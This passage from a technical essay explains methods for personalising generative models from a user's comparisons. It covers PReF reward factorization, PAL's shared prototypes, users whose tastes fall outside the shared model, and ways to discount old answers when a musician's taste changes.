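Showing four images instead of two raised another measure of similarity from 0.81 to 0.94. Both versions ran for 50 rounds, so users who were shown four images at a time saw twice as many in total, which may explain some of the gain. Six images were barely better than four, and ten were worse, apparently because people chose less reliably among so many.

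The paper acknowledges that users wait between rounds but doesn't report how long. The distortions start at the first denoising step, so the system must generate all 200 images from scratch. At 5 seconds per image, that would take 17 minutes, while the user's choices would take about 5 minutes at the speed of Owaki and colleagues' participants. A generator that needs 0.2 seconds per image would cut the generation time to 40 seconds, but only if MultiBO works on a model with so few denoising steps.

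Some searches stalled because all four images were about equally good or bad, so the user's choice carried little information. Others might have needed more than 50 rounds, or changes that the distortions can't make. Each search also produces only one image, and the user has to start again for a new prompt.

### Learning from other people's answers

The musician could give fewer answers if the system already knew how people's tastes tend to vary. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, developed a method for this called PReF. It assumes that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same few functions:

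$$r_i(x)=\lambda_{i1}\phi_1(x)+\lambda_{i2}\phi_2(x)+\dots+\lambda_{iJ}\phi_J(x).$$

Everyone shares the same functions φ, but each person i has their own weights λ<sub>i</sub>. Suppose melody A scores 1 for rhythm and 0 for ease of singing, and melody B scores 0 and 1. Someone with weights of 2 and 1 gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, so they choose A 73% of the time. Someone with weights of 0 and 1 chooses A 27% of the time.

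PReF finds these functions without anyone having to name them. It starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of outputs, where each entry records which output that person preferred. If a few shared qualities explain most choices, a weighted sum of a few patterns across the columns can approximate each row. Singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, finds the patterns that give the best approximation. In one experiment, the table had 84 rows and 100 columns, or 8,400 entries. Eight patterns and each person's weights on them take 1,472 numbers.

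These patterns are a starting point, because the table contains yes-or-no answers and the model needs probabilities. PReF trains a neural network to calculate the patterns from a text, so it can score texts outside the table. It then uses the Bradley–Terry loss to adjust the network and everyone's weights together. Doubling a function and halving everyone's weight on it changes no prediction, so PReF also penalises large weights to control the scale. When Shenfeld and colleagues left out either the penalty or the starting patterns, results varied more between training runs.

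For a new user, the functions stay fixed and the system only has to fit a handful of weights by logistic regression, which is fast and can't get stuck in a local optimum. In simulations, 15 questions chosen for their uncertainty did as well as more than 40 random ones. At 4 seconds per answer, choosing questions this way would save time as long as the system took less than about 6.7 seconds to choose each one. A reward model trained on one simulated user alone needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance. The musician would need nine hours to make 500 comparisons, compared with 16 minutes for 15.

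PReF also did better than written instructions. Participants in an earlier survey had described how they wanted a chatbot to answer, and language models imitating those participants judged the responses. They preferred responses that followed the descriptions to ordinary ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five comparisons. This suggests that even a few comparisons can convey a person's taste better than a description can, although the test measured only how well the responses satisfied the imitations, not the participants themselves.

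Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each answered 15 questions so that the system could learn their weights, then compared 15 personalised answers with ordinary ones from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The volunteers preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). PReF could not retrain GPT-4o, so it had the model revise each ordinary answer in many styles and picked the version with the highest learned reward.

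This is good evidence that people preferred the selected answers, but weaker evidence that the system had learned their individual tastes. Every personalised answer was a revision of the ordinary one, and the volunteers may have liked some styles for reasons most people share. Comparing the personalised answers with revisions chosen for the average volunteer would have distinguished individual tastes from shared ones.

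### Shared prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shares information between people in another way. One version of the method gives each person an ideal point, as PrefGen does, but places it at a weighted average of a few prototypes that everyone shares. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If one prototype is at 0 (sparse melodies) and another is at 1 (busy melodies), a person with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 has an ideal point of 0.7. The system learns the prototypes from everyone's answers, and a new user's answers only have to determine the weights.

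The theory behind PAL separates two sources of error. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error for a new user is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}},$$

where N is the number of earlier users, D the number of features of each output, K the number of prototypes and m the number of answers from the new user. The first term falls as more people contribute. Only the new user can reduce the second, and halving it takes four times as many answers.

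In a test on summaries of online posts, PAL predicted 91.6% of new users' choices after ten answers each, compared with 92.8% for users in the training data. An earlier personalised method predicted about 55%. However, the data contained only two tastes, for longer and for shorter summaries, so ten answers were plenty to tell which one a user had. On real choices between images, PAL predicted 70.5% correctly, against 68.0% for a leading reward model. Since even a single prototype could beat that model, this gain is little evidence that personalisation helps. Chen and colleagues suspect that the labelling instructions had made people's answers too alike.

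Shenfeld and colleagues, who developed PReF, compared it with PAL on their simulated users. After 20 answers, judges preferred PReF's responses to ordinary ones 85% of the time and PAL's 61% of the time. The comparison used the developers' own dataset, which they had built from a few independent traits. Data built this way suits PReF's weighted sum, so PAL might do better on other data.

### A user unlike the rest

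Both methods depend on the new user resembling earlier ones in some way. If PAL's prototypes are at 0 and 1, its estimate for a user whose ideal is 1.4 can get no closer than 1, however many questions the user answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding prototypes as new users arrive. PReF's weights can be very large or negative, so it can represent someone who wants more of a quality than any earlier user, or the opposite of what everyone else wants.

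Neither method can represent a quality that the shared functions don't measure. If earlier users never cared whether a melody was easy to sing, two melodies that differ only in that respect will get the same score. Even if the musician kept choosing the singable one, her weights couldn't capture that preference. In PReF's human test, some volunteers almost always chose the personalised answer while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of attributes may have lacked the qualities that mattered to the second group.

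A system could look for this problem by predicting her answers to some random pairs before she gives them. Fifteen pairs would be a weak test, because guessing gets at least 11 right 6% of the time. If the predictions kept failing, the system could add a personal correction to the shared reward,

$$r(x)=\lambda\cdot\phi(x)+g(x),$$

with a penalty that keeps g near zero until her answers consistently require it. She would start with the benefit of other people's answers and gradually replace what didn't fit. The correction would still need many more comparisons than the weights.

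A suitable table of answers about melodies also doesn't exist yet. PReF needs many people to judge the same pairs, and Shenfeld and colleagues found so few such datasets that they had to simulate most of theirs. Having 84 people each judge the same 100 pairs of 16-bar melodies would take 149 hours of listening in total, or under two hours per person. That is a lot for one musician but a modest project for a company or research group, and it would only have to be done once.

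### When her taste changes

All these methods assume that an answer stays true. The musician may tire of a rhythm after an hour, or want something slower because she has started a different song. Viewers in the facial-expression study looked sadder as the session went on, regardless of the drawing. If the system gives every answer full weight, 50 old answers can outweigh 10 new ones.

One remedy is to give old answers less weight by multiplying each answer's loss by γ<sup>a</sup>, where a is the number of answers she has given since. With γ = 0.95, an answer from an hour ago, 56 comparisons back, has 6% of its original weight. But the estimate can then never be more precise than one from 39 equally weighted answers. If she labelled melodies close to her threshold, the standard error would never fall below about 0.32.

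A Kalman filter can discount old answers by adding a little uncertainty after each new one. Take the earlier example of a single direction of taste, where the variance starts at 0.07 and the first answer moves the estimate by 0.2. If the filter adds 0.001 to the variance after each answer, the variance settles at about 0.017 instead of shrinking towards zero. From then on, an answer as uncertain as the first moves the estimate by about 0.06, so the system can keep tracking changes in her taste.

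The system should discount old yes-or-no labels faster than old comparisons, because when a user's standard becomes stricter, her old labels become wrong but her old comparisons do not. It could keep comparisons for several sessions and phase out labels within one. Replacing the labels takes little effort, since four of them can roughly locate the threshold in a ranked list.

Forgetting old answers can also undo the constraint. Suppose the user rejected several melodies with endlessly repeated notes on the first day, and the actor learned to avoid them. She then hears no more of them, so no new rejections replace the old ones as they lose weight. The reward model may begin to overrate such melodies again, and the actor could start producing them again. To prevent this, the system could keep a small set of clear acceptances and rejections at full weight, and drop one only when she reverses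 it.

The system can check whether she has changed her mind by repeating old questions, but it has to choose pairs of melodies whose scores are far apart. If the scores differ by 1, there is a 39% chance that her two answers will differ even if her taste stays the same. If they differ by 3, the chance is 9%, and she would reverse three or more answers to ten such questions only about 5% of the time. Ten repeats take nearly eleven minutes, which is too long to do every hour but might be reasonable when she comes back after a few months to start a new album.
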